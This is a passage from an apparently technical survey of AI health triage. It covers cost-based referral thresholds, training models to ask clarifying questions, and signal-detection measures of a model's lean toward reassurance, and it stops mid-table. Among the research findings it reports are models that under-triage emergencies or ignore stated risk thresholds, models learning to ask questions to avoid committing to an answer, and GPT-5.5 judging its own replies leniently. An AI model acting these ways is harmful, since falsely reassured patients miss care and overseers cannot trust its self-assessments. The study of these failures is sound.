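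Models may also ignore a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon told 12 versions of small models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to being offered the option to abstain rather than to the level of risk.

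*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a related failure on difficult exam questions, where models kept answering even when the stated penalty for an error was much larger than the reward for a correct answer, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Yamin and colleagues had more success, perhaps because they used newer models and explicitly told them to minimise the expected cost. Applying the threshold outside the model means the model doesn't have to follow that instruction, but this still requires a usable probability.

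### Costs that differ between people

A hospital visit is a much greater burden for some people than for others. Suppose two people each have a 2% risk and *M* is 100 for both, but *F* is 4 for the first and 20 for the second, who lives hours from the nearest hospital and would lose a day's pay. The second person's threshold is 16.7%. Answering "yes" to the warning-sign question raises the risk to only 15.5%, so the second person is reassured while the first is referred with the same symptoms.

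Missing context can therefore include facts about costs as well as symptoms. A user's distance from a hospital could change the advice, even though it doesn't indicate whether they are ill. The people with health anxiety whom Guo and colleagues want to protect also have a high *F*.

A strong objection to adjusting the threshold this way is that a model that gave less urgent advice to everyone with a high *F* would tell poor and remote patients to stay at home at levels of risk where it would send others to hospital. Their illness would be just as dangerous, and *M* may be higher for them because help would take longer to arrive if they got worse. A fairer response is to look for an easier or cheaper way to get checked, such as a call to a nurse, and to tell the person the risk so that they can decide for themselves whether to make the journey.

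The people who set the ratio may not bear the costs. A developer may face a lawsuit over a missed emergency but pays nothing for a needless visit, which gives it a reason to set *M* too high. A health service that pays for every visit has the opposite incentive. Stating the ratio openly would at least let patients and doctors challenge it.

### Many small false alarms

A needless referral may be a small burden for one person, but a widely used model can produce many of them. In the test by Yamin and colleagues, the leading models caught 94–100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12–28% of other cases. Among 10,000 people with a 2% risk, there would be 200 emergencies, and false alarms at those rates would lead to roughly 1,200 to 2,700 needless trips to an emergency department.

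These visits can harm people who never used the model. Linzmayer and colleagues note that over-triage can add to crowding in emergency departments and draw resources away from other patients. *F* should include that harm, which rises as a department fills up, so a threshold that suits a quiet night may be too low during a flu epidemic.

A small rise in *F* can change the advice. If one needless visit in 100 delays care for someone else at a cost of 100, *F* increases from 4 to 5 and the threshold from 3.8% to 4.8%. In the 30% case, the risk after a "no" is 4.5%, now just below the threshold. Asking first becomes better than referring at once, although it saves only 0.15 per person before counting the cost of the question.

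In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested how the choice of error costs affects which model looks best. They work for a company that provides AI triage to clinics in Nigeria. They had three models assess 200 invented patients with fever, half of whom needed immediate referral, and scored each model under three sets of costs.

| Priority | Best of the three models | Average cost | Simple policy for comparison |
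|---|---|---|---|
| Catching emergencies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | Refer everyone immediately: 0.70 |
| Protecting hospital capacity | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.31 | Refer everyone the same day: 1.33 |
| Balance of the two | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.86 | Not reported |

When missed emergencies were penalized heavily and extra referrals lightly, sending every patient to hospital immediately beat all three models. When hospital capacity mattered most, Llama 3.1 8B won, although it had downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies from immediate to same-day referral. Gabriel and Olawuyi argue from the three different winners that a single ranking cannot guide every clinic. The capacity result also suggests that their penalty for delaying emergencies was too low in that setting, because few clinics would knowingly choose a model that delays three-quarters of them.

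## Training models to ask when it helps

Calculating the value of each question during a conversation takes extra computing and requires usable probabilities. A developer can instead train a model to ask in the right places without this calculation. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. Training usually rewards each reply on its own, which puts questions at a disadvantage.

### Why preference training may discourage questions

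In preference training, people choose the better of two replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the chosen ones. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this teaches models not to ask questions. Raters usually see only the conversation so far and the two replies. A complete answer looks useful even if it relies on a guess about what the person meant, while a question becomes useful only a turn later.

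Suppose ten people ask "Who played Annie?", and five mean the 1982 film, three the 1999 film and two the 2014 film. An answer about the 1982 film satisfies five of them. Asking "Which version?" can satisfy all ten, but only after they reply, so a rater who sees only the model's first response will probably prefer the answer. Similarly, a rater comparing "drink some water and lie down" with "is one side of your body weak?" as responses to a health question doesn't find out that the person would have said yes.

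The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model, a program that predicts which reply raters would prefer, to choose between clarifying questions. The reward model had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They then trained three language models on its choices. One improved by 2.4 points on a 100-point measure of answer quality, and the other two changed by less than one point. Single-reply preferences were therefore a poor guide to which questions are useful. But the test compared questions only with other questions, so it does not show that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions.

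Preference training also can't be the only cause. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) found that GPT-3 models rarely asked for clarification when questions were ambiguous. They report that their main model had learned from ordinary text and written demonstrations, without preference comparisons. They suspect the training text contained few conversations with clarifying questions. If so, preference training may reinforce a tendency that models already have.

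### Early methods

CLAM uses prompts and involves no training. The first prompt contains a few labelled examples, which the model uses to judge whether a new question is ambiguous. If it is, a second prompt makes the model write a clarifying question, and the model then answers using the user's reply.

Kuhn and colleagues tested CLAM on 200 pairs of trivia questions, each with a complete version and a vague one, such as "Where in England was she born?" A needless question reduced the credit for a correct answer by 20%. GPT-3 scored 34.3% by default, 37.5% when told to ask if a question was unclear, 48.3% when it always asked, and 54.4% with CLAM. Without the penalty, always asking scored 53.5% and CLAM 54.8%, so most of CLAM's advantage over always asking came from the assumed penalty.

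Zhang and colleagues built the later benefit of a question into training. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take a query for which human annotators found several acceptable answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model play each user. It receives the answer that user wants and replies to each clarifying question accordingly.
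4. Have another model answer the original query using that reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted, and score the direct answer in the same way.
6. Rank the replies, with ties going to the direct answer, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

For "Who played Annie?", the procedure would create three simulated users, one for each film. The direct answer would satisfy only one of them, while a good clarifying question would satisfy all three. The procedure gives each meaning equal weight, regardless of how many real people intend it.

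On 1,960 test questions, models trained this way to always ask scored 32.8 to 36.5, compared with 28.3 to 30.9 when the reward model had ranked the questions. Models that never asked scored between 21 and 25. The method was less effective at teaching models when to ask than what to ask. Models that could choose whether to ask scored only 24.3 to 29.1, and the Llama 2 version's choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices.

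Asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, which is suspicious because those questions need no clarification. The simulated user had the correct answer, which a real person asking a question usually doesn't. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but other replies may have hinted at it.

### CIGAsk: rewarding when and how to ask

CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, September 2026) rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. The researchers first trained small Qwen2.5 models on example conversations. The models then practised with GPT-4o, which played the user and was given the full question the user meant. The models made five attempts at each query, with up to three clarifying questions per attempt, and training reinforced the attempts that earned higher rewards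 than the others.

The first part of the reward, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the final answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The second part is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the query ambiguous.

| | Model asks at least once | Model never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear query | −0.30 | 0 |

Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus, only the reward for a good answer. Suppose a model thinks a query is ambiguous with probability *q*. Its expected bonus is 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) if it asks and −0.3*q* if it doesn't. Asking is better when 0.9*q* > 0.3, or *q* > 1/3. The bonus alone therefore favours asking about some queries that the model thinks are probably clear. Changing 0.3 to another value would not move this threshold, because the value cancels out. The real threshold may differ, since answer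 quality also counts and training rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

The third part gives credit for each question. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The information gain is

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

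The reward for the question is 0.3 × IG. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, IG is log 4, or 1.39, and the reward is 0.42. IG is limited to between −0.5 and 2.0, so the reward for each question is between −0.15 and 0.60 before rescaling. This reward applies to the individual question, while the others apply to the whole conversation, so a useful question can receive more than a wasted one in the same successful conversation.

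Li, Wu and Meng trained and tested the method separately on three datasets. PACIFIC has questions about financial tables (16% of them ambiguous), AbgCoQA has questions about text passages (22%), and AmbigNQ has general knowledge questions (79%). In one PACIFIC query, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a past loss that can reduce its later taxes, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", got no new information and answered incorrectly. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

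The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 PACIFIC queries. Answer quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer quality | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
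| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without credit for each question | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity bonus had a far larger effect on how often the model asked than credit for each question, which mainly improved the answers that followed. Without the bonus, the model's questions were also about twice as likely to fail, for example because the model answered them itself without waiting for the user. Scoring the questions with the model being trained, instead of a frozen copy, reduced answer quality to 0.607.

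The 26% rate of asking on clear queries leads to many unnecessary questions because clear queries are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, the model asked about roughly 270 ambiguous queries and 430 clear ones, so about 60% of the queries it asked about needed no question.

The results depend on the underlying model. When Li, Wu and Meng applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, the model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, and its answer quality was 0.774. SGP, an earlier training method, had reached 0.726 with the same model, although that test used an equal mix of ambiguous and clear queries.

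CIGAsk did better than training on examples alone, scoring 0.724 compared with 0.638 on AbgCoQA and answering 51.1% of AmbigNQ questions exactly right compared with 10.9%. The model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of queries in two general knowledge tests it had not trained on, so it had not learned to question everything. But each main result comes from a single training run, and the method requires someone to label which queries are ambiguous. In medicine, that person would have to decide which omitted symptoms matter.

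### Choosing what to ask

A model can ask at the right time and still ask the wrong thing. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, tested this by removing one necessary fact from trivia problems that require several facts. The model being tested asked a question, and a second model chose a reply from a list containing the missing fact and about 40 others. A third model then tried to solve the problem with that reply. If *R* is the quality of its answer, the share of the loss that the question recovered is

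100 × (*R* with reply − *R* with fact missing) / (*R* with all facts − *R* with fact missing).

According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much missing information as people's. The figure is about 55% in the paper's results for the 400 problems that both attempted, where GPT-4o's questions recovered 46.2% of the lost answer quality and human questions recovered 84.4%. A single member of the research team, who knew how the test worked, asked all the human questions.

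GPT-4o sometimes asked for information it already had. One problem included the fact that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration, and the question was when that president was in office. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, while the human asked when Nixon was president.

Toles and colleagues then had Llama 3 8B write questions for other problems, with up to 40 attempts per problem, and trained it on questions that drew out the missing fact. Its recovery rate on the full test set rose from 26.9% to 37.2%, so a model can improve without human examples of good questions.

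GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better on these trivia problems, but choosing what to ask remains difficult on other tasks. As described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol asked a question or named a source that resolved the gap in only 13.6% of Ma and colleagues' research methods. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about information that affects the task and that users can realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Whether users can answer also matters in medicine, where few people can report their blood carbon dioxide but most can say whether they can finish a sentence without stopping for breath.

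A question may reveal something about the user without helping the model decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help it choose, but asking when the user needs to arrive might.

CLEAT trains a model by running the same conversation in two ways. In one, the model asks a particular question, and in the other it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking a different question. The question's value is the difference between the two average results, so it has no value if the model would have done just as well without it. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, and on a travel task it beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points.

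### Weighting rewards by severity

A reward that treats all errors alike can teach a model to skip questions that catch rare emergencies. In an invented example, a model receives 1 for correct advice and 0 for wrong advice, and each question it asks subtracts 0.03. In 2% of cases, one particular question would reveal an emergency that the model would otherwise miss. Always asking it yields an average reward of 0.97, while never asking yields 0.98, so training favours not asking. If the reward for missing an emergency is −5 instead of 0, the average for never asking falls to 0.88, and training favours asking.

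Several teams published work in 2026 that gives extra weight to dangerous errors. The most direct test is in *Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 1 + 2*w*, where *w* runs from 0 for the mildest disease in the dataset to 1 for the most severe, so the penalty ranges from 1 to 3. The penalty for declining to diagnose is 0.5. The researchers used these penalties to calculate the value of information for each possible question, and used that value to choose training examples.

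The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B to choose questions with the highest value on this scale and another to choose questions that most reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis. They tested both on 1,000 simulated patients with nine similar diseases. Of the 667 more serious cases, the severity-weighted version failed to diagnose 4.55% (about 30 patients), compared with 6.45% (43 patients) for the other. It asked only 0.14 more questions per patient. A third version, trained to treat all wrong diagnoses as equally serious, failed to diagnose 6.90% of the more serious cases, compared with 4.35% for the severity-weighted version in the same training run. This suggests the severity weights caused the improvement.

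The result has several limits. With only one question allowed, the severity-weighted version missed slightly more serious cases than the version that reduced uncertainty. A fixed rule determined when to stop asking, so the models learned only what to ask. A failed diagnosis could also mean mistaking one serious disease for another, which isn't false reassurance.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes how Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct psychiatric interviews. The model earns up to 3 points for clinical quality. It loses 2 points for settling on a diagnosis too early, 2 for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for under-triage, but only the largest penalty in each of two groups counts. On 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe replies, under-triage fell from 30.5% to 12.9%.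 The researchers did not include over-triage among the three safety failures they tracked, so part of the gain could come from the model being more cautious with everyone.

*CRS-Triage* (2026) reports that a heavier penalty for under-triage made a triage classifier under-triage fewer patients but over-triage more. The classifier works from patient data and does not ask questions, so it can't reduce both errors by gathering more information.

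### Asking too much or too little

Rewarding questions can teach a model to ask about everything, which wastes people's time and can make answers worse. In the PACIFIC test, forcing the untrained model to ask first reduced its answer quality from 0.312 to 0.177. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) examined conversations where a model had to work out what a speaker was referring to. One method that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for answering directly, so its questions lengthened the conversations without improving accuracy. General-purpose models can also ask too much. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) classifies GPT-5.2 as an "over-clarifier" on long tasks.

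A model may also learn to ask questions to avoid committing to an answer. If training deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for another question, asking is always the safer choice for an unsure model.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) discourages endless asking by deducting 2 points if the model is still asking on its last turn, twice the penalty for a wrong final answer. It also deducts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses the relevant gap. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) instead rewards clarification only if the final answer is correct, with a larger reward for fewer turns. This removes the benefit of asking endlessly, but it could also discourage a question that is needed only in rare cases.

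In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) observed both kinds of failure. They trained the small medical model MedGemma-4B on simulated cases with a penalty for each question and a known best sequence of questions and actions. When the reward depended only on the final result and the number of questions, the model often committed too early, sometimes after a single question. Also rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty improved results in all three training runs on the diagnostic task.

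A third version trained the model to explore separately from deciding. At its peak in training, it did best on high-risk cases but asked too many questions about minor ones. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the ideal was to collect four findings before recommending emergency treatment. The model trained only on results stopped after one. The version given credit for useful questions collected four, and the exploring version collected eight.

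The average reward can hide such failures. When Murphy and Saenz started with a model that already asked carefully, further training raised its average reward by removing questions but made it worse on high-risk cases. But the evidence on emergencies is very limited, because the diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases.

### Learning from users who always answer

Most of these methods train on simulated users because a model needs thousands of practice conversations. In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o played the user, always replied and could see the full intended question. A real user might not know the answer, misunderstand the question or leave. Training only with cooperative users gives a model no incentive to put safety advice before its question, because those users never leave without replying.

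Wrong replies can also spoil the training. Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a small Qwen model that often contradicted the user's intended meaning. It replied correctly to only one of eight ambiguous queries they checked. In one case, the user meant general and administrative expenses, but the Qwen model answered "research and development". CIGAsk gives little or no credit to a good question if the reply is wrong. The trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries, down from 87.3%, and its answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.677. A somewhat larger Qwen simulator gave almost the same results as GPT-4o.

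More realistic simulated users reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the psychiatric training, simulated patients could withhold information, play down symptoms, exaggerate or forget, and they disclosed more when the model built rapport. Training penalised the model if it reached 30 turns in an interview. The trained model took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients, but 60 when psychiatrists played the patients and there was no turn limit. One of those interviews reached 165 turns.

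The original model took a median of 8 turns with both simulated and human patients, so the simulation did not show how long the trained model's interviews could become. Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate the effect of the human patients from that of the different chat interface. The psychiatrists who graded the transcripts still preferred the trained model's interviews in 46 of 60 pairs, but people seeking help may be less willing than paid role-players to answer 60 messages.

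## Measuring a lean toward reassurance

Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric interviewer under-triaged less often after training, but that alone doesn't show that it got better at recognising danger. Similarly, if a model misses more emergencies when it has fewer facts, it may have become worse at telling ill people from well ones, more inclined to say "fine", or both.

### Discrimination and lean

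Signal detection theory separates these two changes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, accuracy depends both on how well someone can tell two situations apart and on how cautiously they respond.

We can picture a model as giving every case a danger rating and flagging the cases above a cut-off. The ratings of harmless cases form one bell curve, and the ratings of real problems form another, higher on the scale but overlapping the first. Discrimination (*d*′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Lean (*c*) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres.

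Let *H* be the share of real problems that the model flags and *F* the share of harmless cases that it flags. (In the earlier cost calculations, *F* stood for the cost of a needless referral.) Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods for calculating such measures. The two needed here are:

- *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

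The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A model that guesses at random has a *d*′ of 0. A positive *c* means the model leans toward reassurance, flagging too few cases to be neutral, and a negative *c* means it leans toward alarm.

In an invented example, two models perform equally well with full context and then lose the same facts.

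| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy, equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, both models | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% |
| Context removed, model A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 75% |
| Context removed, model B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 | 77.5% |

For model A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so *d*′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53, and *c* is half of 1.03, or about 0.51. Both models lose about the same amount of discrimination. Model B makes more errors of both kinds and stays close to neutral. Model A's misses rise from 10 to 40 in every 100 real problems while its false alarms halve, so only model A now leans toward reassurance. The accuracy scores, 75% and 77.5%, barely reflect this difference.

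Two models with similarly low accuracy can therefore need opposite remedies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models know when to use an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

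The same researchers also trained four models to act more readily. This shifted the models' lean with no significant change in discrimination, and raised accuracy by one to five percentage points on the researchers' own test. Training on correct answers improved discrimination and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer who knows only that a model misses emergencies doesn't know which kind of training it needs.

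Gabriel and Olawuyi measure lean with what they call the Escalation Bias Index, the share of urgent cases that a model escalates minus the share of minor cases that it correctly leaves alone. Using the table's figures, the index is −0.30 for model A and +0.05 for model B with context removed. A model that escalates everyone scores 1, the maximum. The index is easier to explain than *c*, but it needs to be paired with a measure of discrimination because a perfect model and one that tosses a coin both score 0.

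### A real case that depends on one scenario

Yamin and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other cases to an emergency department. Those rates give a *d*′ of 1.23 and a *c* of 0.67, a strong lean toward reassurance. By the same calculation, the leading models they tested had a *d*′ of at least 2.1. On these figures, ChatGPT Health was worse than those models at recognising emergencies and more inclined to reassure.

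But the 48% comes from only four cases, two of which describe the disputed asthma attack. Without those two, ChatGPT Health caught 27 of 32 emergencies. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, *d*′ rises to 2.3 and *c* falls to 0.14. Most of the apparent lean, and nearly all of the apparent weakness in discrimination, comes from one scenario. The test included too few emergencies for the formulas to measure either reliably.

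Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which z is infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases in that group. A perfect score becomes 87.5% (z = 1.15) with four emergencies and 99.5% (z = 2.58) with 100. A model that made no errors would therefore get a much lower *d*′ on the smaller test.

### The lean on a test and the lean in use

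A *c* of zero is neutral in a statistical sense, but it is rarely the best lean. The best value depends on how common real problems are and on what each error costs. Let *r* be the number of harmless cases multiplied by the cost of a false alarm, divided by the number of real problems multiplied by the cost of a miss. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the lean with the lowest expected cost is

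best *c* = ln(*r*)/*d*′.

With the earlier penalties of 4 for a needless referral and 100 for a missed illness, *r* is (98 × 4)/(2 × 100), or 1.96, if 2% of people are ill. With a *d*′ of 1.53, the best *c* is then 0.44. Model A, which leans toward reassurance, has a *c* close to that and an average penalty of 1.19 per person, compared with 1.38 for model B. If 10% are ill, the best *c* is −0.67, and model B does much better, with an average penalty of 2.90 compared with 4.36 for model A.

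Losing information lowers *d*′, and because *d*′ is in the denominator, the best lean moves further from zero in whichever direction it already pointed. As in the base-rate argument, a model that responds perfectly to missing context at 2% risk should become more reassuring, so a rise in *c* doesn't by itself show faulty reasoning. Showing faulty reasoning requires specifying how common the problem is and how much harm each kind of error does, or at least comparing the rise with the one those figures would justify.

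Doctors' leans also differ between tests and practice. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had 45 emergency physicians decide which simulated injured patients to transfer to a specialist trauma centre. Half of the injury cases were severe. The physicians transferred 84% of the severe cases and 37% of the minor ones, which gives a *c* of −0.33, a lean toward caution.

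The researchers then examined the records of 38 of the same physicians. In a typical year, the median physician saw nine severely injured patients and transferred two, and saw 579 patients with minor injuries and transferred 15. Treating those medians as one physician's record gives a *c* of roughly 1.4, a very strong lean against transfer. The researchers' own measure of lean uses only the false alarm rate, so its values are not comparable with values of *c*. Physicians' readiness to transfer patients in the simulation also did not correlate significantly with their readiness to do so in practice.

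The rarity of severe injuries probably explains part of this change. The simulation also made transfers easier to arrange than they are in a hospital, and the sample was small. A language model could also behave differently when half of its cases are emergencies. In Dong and colleagues' tool experiments, a model's lean on one test generally did not predict its lean on others. A single benchmark can therefore show how missing facts changed a model's answers, but not how reassuring the model is in general.

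*d*′ also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this assumption failed in all 42 conditions of an experiment on three small, older models. The experiment used the probability a model gave to its own answer as evidence for telling correct answers to factual questions from wrong ones, and this evidence was more spread out for correct answers. When the widths differ, moving the cut-off changes *d*′ even if the model's ability stays the same. In an invented example where one curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the other, lowering the false alarm rate from 20% to 2% raises *d*′ from 1.8 to 2.3.

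Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting the model's probability for each case and calculating *H* and *F* at many cut-offs. The area under the resulting curve is another measure of discrimination, but it doesn't always agree with adjusted versions of *d*′. In one of Cacioli's comparisons, Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B on the adjusted measure but lower on the area under the curve. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before seeing the results.

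### Deleting half of the last message

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026), a physician, tested how models respond to incomplete health questions by removing the second half of the user's final message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it gave a confident, definitive answer.

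With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 6% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. In one conversation, a woman who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. GPT-5.5 wrote the full plan without saying that important details might be missing.

These rates measure premature commitment but don't show which way the answers leaned. A reply that confidently sent a healthy person to hospital would fail in the same way as a falsely reassuring one. The test also didn't penalize hedging when a message was complete, so a model that always asked a question would have passed every time.

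The deletions were often poor. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and judged only 19 to be underdetermined. The other 14 were still answerable, and 7 of the 33 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where clinical uncertainty doesn't matter. In 24 messages, the cut fell in the middle of a word. One ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and Gemini detected the break, guessed the rest of the question and answered it. A broken word is much easier to notice than an unmentioned symptom.

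Multiple-choice questions provide a second example of faulty deletion. Afrasyab removed the patient's details and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." On one medical exam, models did not choose that option in 10–20% of questions. On another, they did not choose it in 86–92%, but those questions were short and often answerable without the removed text. Without checking whether the questions were still answerable, a reader could take the second figure to mean that models almost never recognise missing context.

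### How lenient model judges are

Afrasyab then had four models judge the same 200 replies. The choice of judge mattered most for GPT-5.5, whose failure rate was 14% when it judged itself and averaged 30% when the other three models judged it. This moved it from second best to third. Because the experiment used only one model from each company, it can't distinguish favouritism toward a company's products from familiarity with a particular style of writing.

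Two independent clinicians also assessed 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Who judged | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four models were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. So there is good evidence that GPT-5.5 is too generous as a judge, but for the other three models the evidence depends on which clinician they are compared with. The gap between the models and the combined human verdict was 29 points among messages that Afrasyab considered clinical and truly underdetermined, compared with 21 points in the whole sample. The combined verdict includes Afrasyab's own ratings.

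The two clinicians agreed on 74% of the replies. Afrasyab suggests that they may have applied different but reasonable policies, with one expecting the model to clarify before advising and the other accepting conditional safety advice. If so, adding more judges won't settle which replies are right. The benchmark's designers have to decide whether a conditional answer passes and state the rule in the instructions.

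The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four models approved. Still, requiring all four models to approve a reply reduced mistaken approvals, by that clinician's standard, from 17 with GPT-5.5 alone to 8. Fifty replies are too few to recommend that rule with confidence.

### Questioning a simulated patient

No user answers the model's questions in Afrasyab's test, but a simulated patient does in the interactive benchmark from Zhu and colleagues' *ELICITED*. The benchmark uses records of 4,041 emergency department visits. The model being tested plays the triage clinician, sees the patient's age, sex, vital signs and some earlier diagnoses, and has up to ten rounds to ask about the rest. A second model plays the patient in the same way for every clinician model, and a checking program accepts only facts that appear in the record.

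The 11 clinician models performed almost identically at first, drawing out about 19% of the available facts after two questions and about 53% after six. By the tenth question, coverage ranged from 58.1% for two of the open models to 68.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.6 at 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 63.9%. The limit on rounds keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise a model could raise its coverage by asking repetitive questions.

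Coverage counts every fact equally, so it doesn't show whether a model asked about the one that mattered. The researchers also fed the facts to a fixed statistical program that predicts urgency, and its predictions became more certain as it received more facts. This is also weak evidence of good questioning, because a prediction can become more certain and still be wrong.

For the triage decision itself, Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same finished conversations. The models assigned one of five levels, from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least, and the researchers compared the results with the levels that hospital staff had recorded. If *y* is the recorded level and *ŷ* the model's level, the measure of severe under-triage is

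U(*r*) = Pr(*ŷ* − *y* ≥ *r*).

U(1) is the share of patients placed at least one level too low in urgency, U(2) the share placed at least two levels too low, and so on. If two models each under-triage 40 patients in 100, one always by one level and the other always by two, both have a U(1) of 40%, but their U(2) values are 0% and 40%. In the study, U(1) ranged from 33.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 62.1% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.6 at 37.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 41.3%. Both of these leading models made fewer multi-level errors than several of the open models.

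GLM-4.7-Flash drew out the most facts as an interviewer and under-triaged most often as a reader, which supports testing the two skills separately. But because every model read the same finished conversation, the under-triage rates don't show how often a model missed an emergency because it had failed to ask a question.

A model can also score well on U(*r*) by never using the low-urgency levels. MedGemma-1.5-4B never assigned level 4 or 5, so it could not label a level 1 or 2 emergency as minor, yet it had the worst overall score for assigning the correct level. Zhu and colleagues don't report the matching measure for over-triage, Pr(*y* − *ŷ* ≥ *r*), which would reveal this problem. Their reference levels are also the decisions of busy staff, who make triage errors themselves.

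The researchers checked whether low confidence could warn of severe errors, in which a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient whom staff had placed at 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were, on average, about as confident in them as in correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors. A hospital might use that difference to send doubtful cases to a nurse, but averages alone can't show how many errors it would catch or how many correct decisions it would also send for review.

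### Building a sound test

A fair test begins with pairs of complete cases that differ in one decisive fact. For example, a woman's headache peaked within seconds in one version, but built up over a day with no danger signs in the other. The tester then deletes the sentence about how the headache began, leaving a message that still reads naturally. Dong and colleagues similarly paired a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, so each tool was right in one room and wrong in the other.

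| Version of the case | Hidden truth | Suitable first reply |
|---|---|---|
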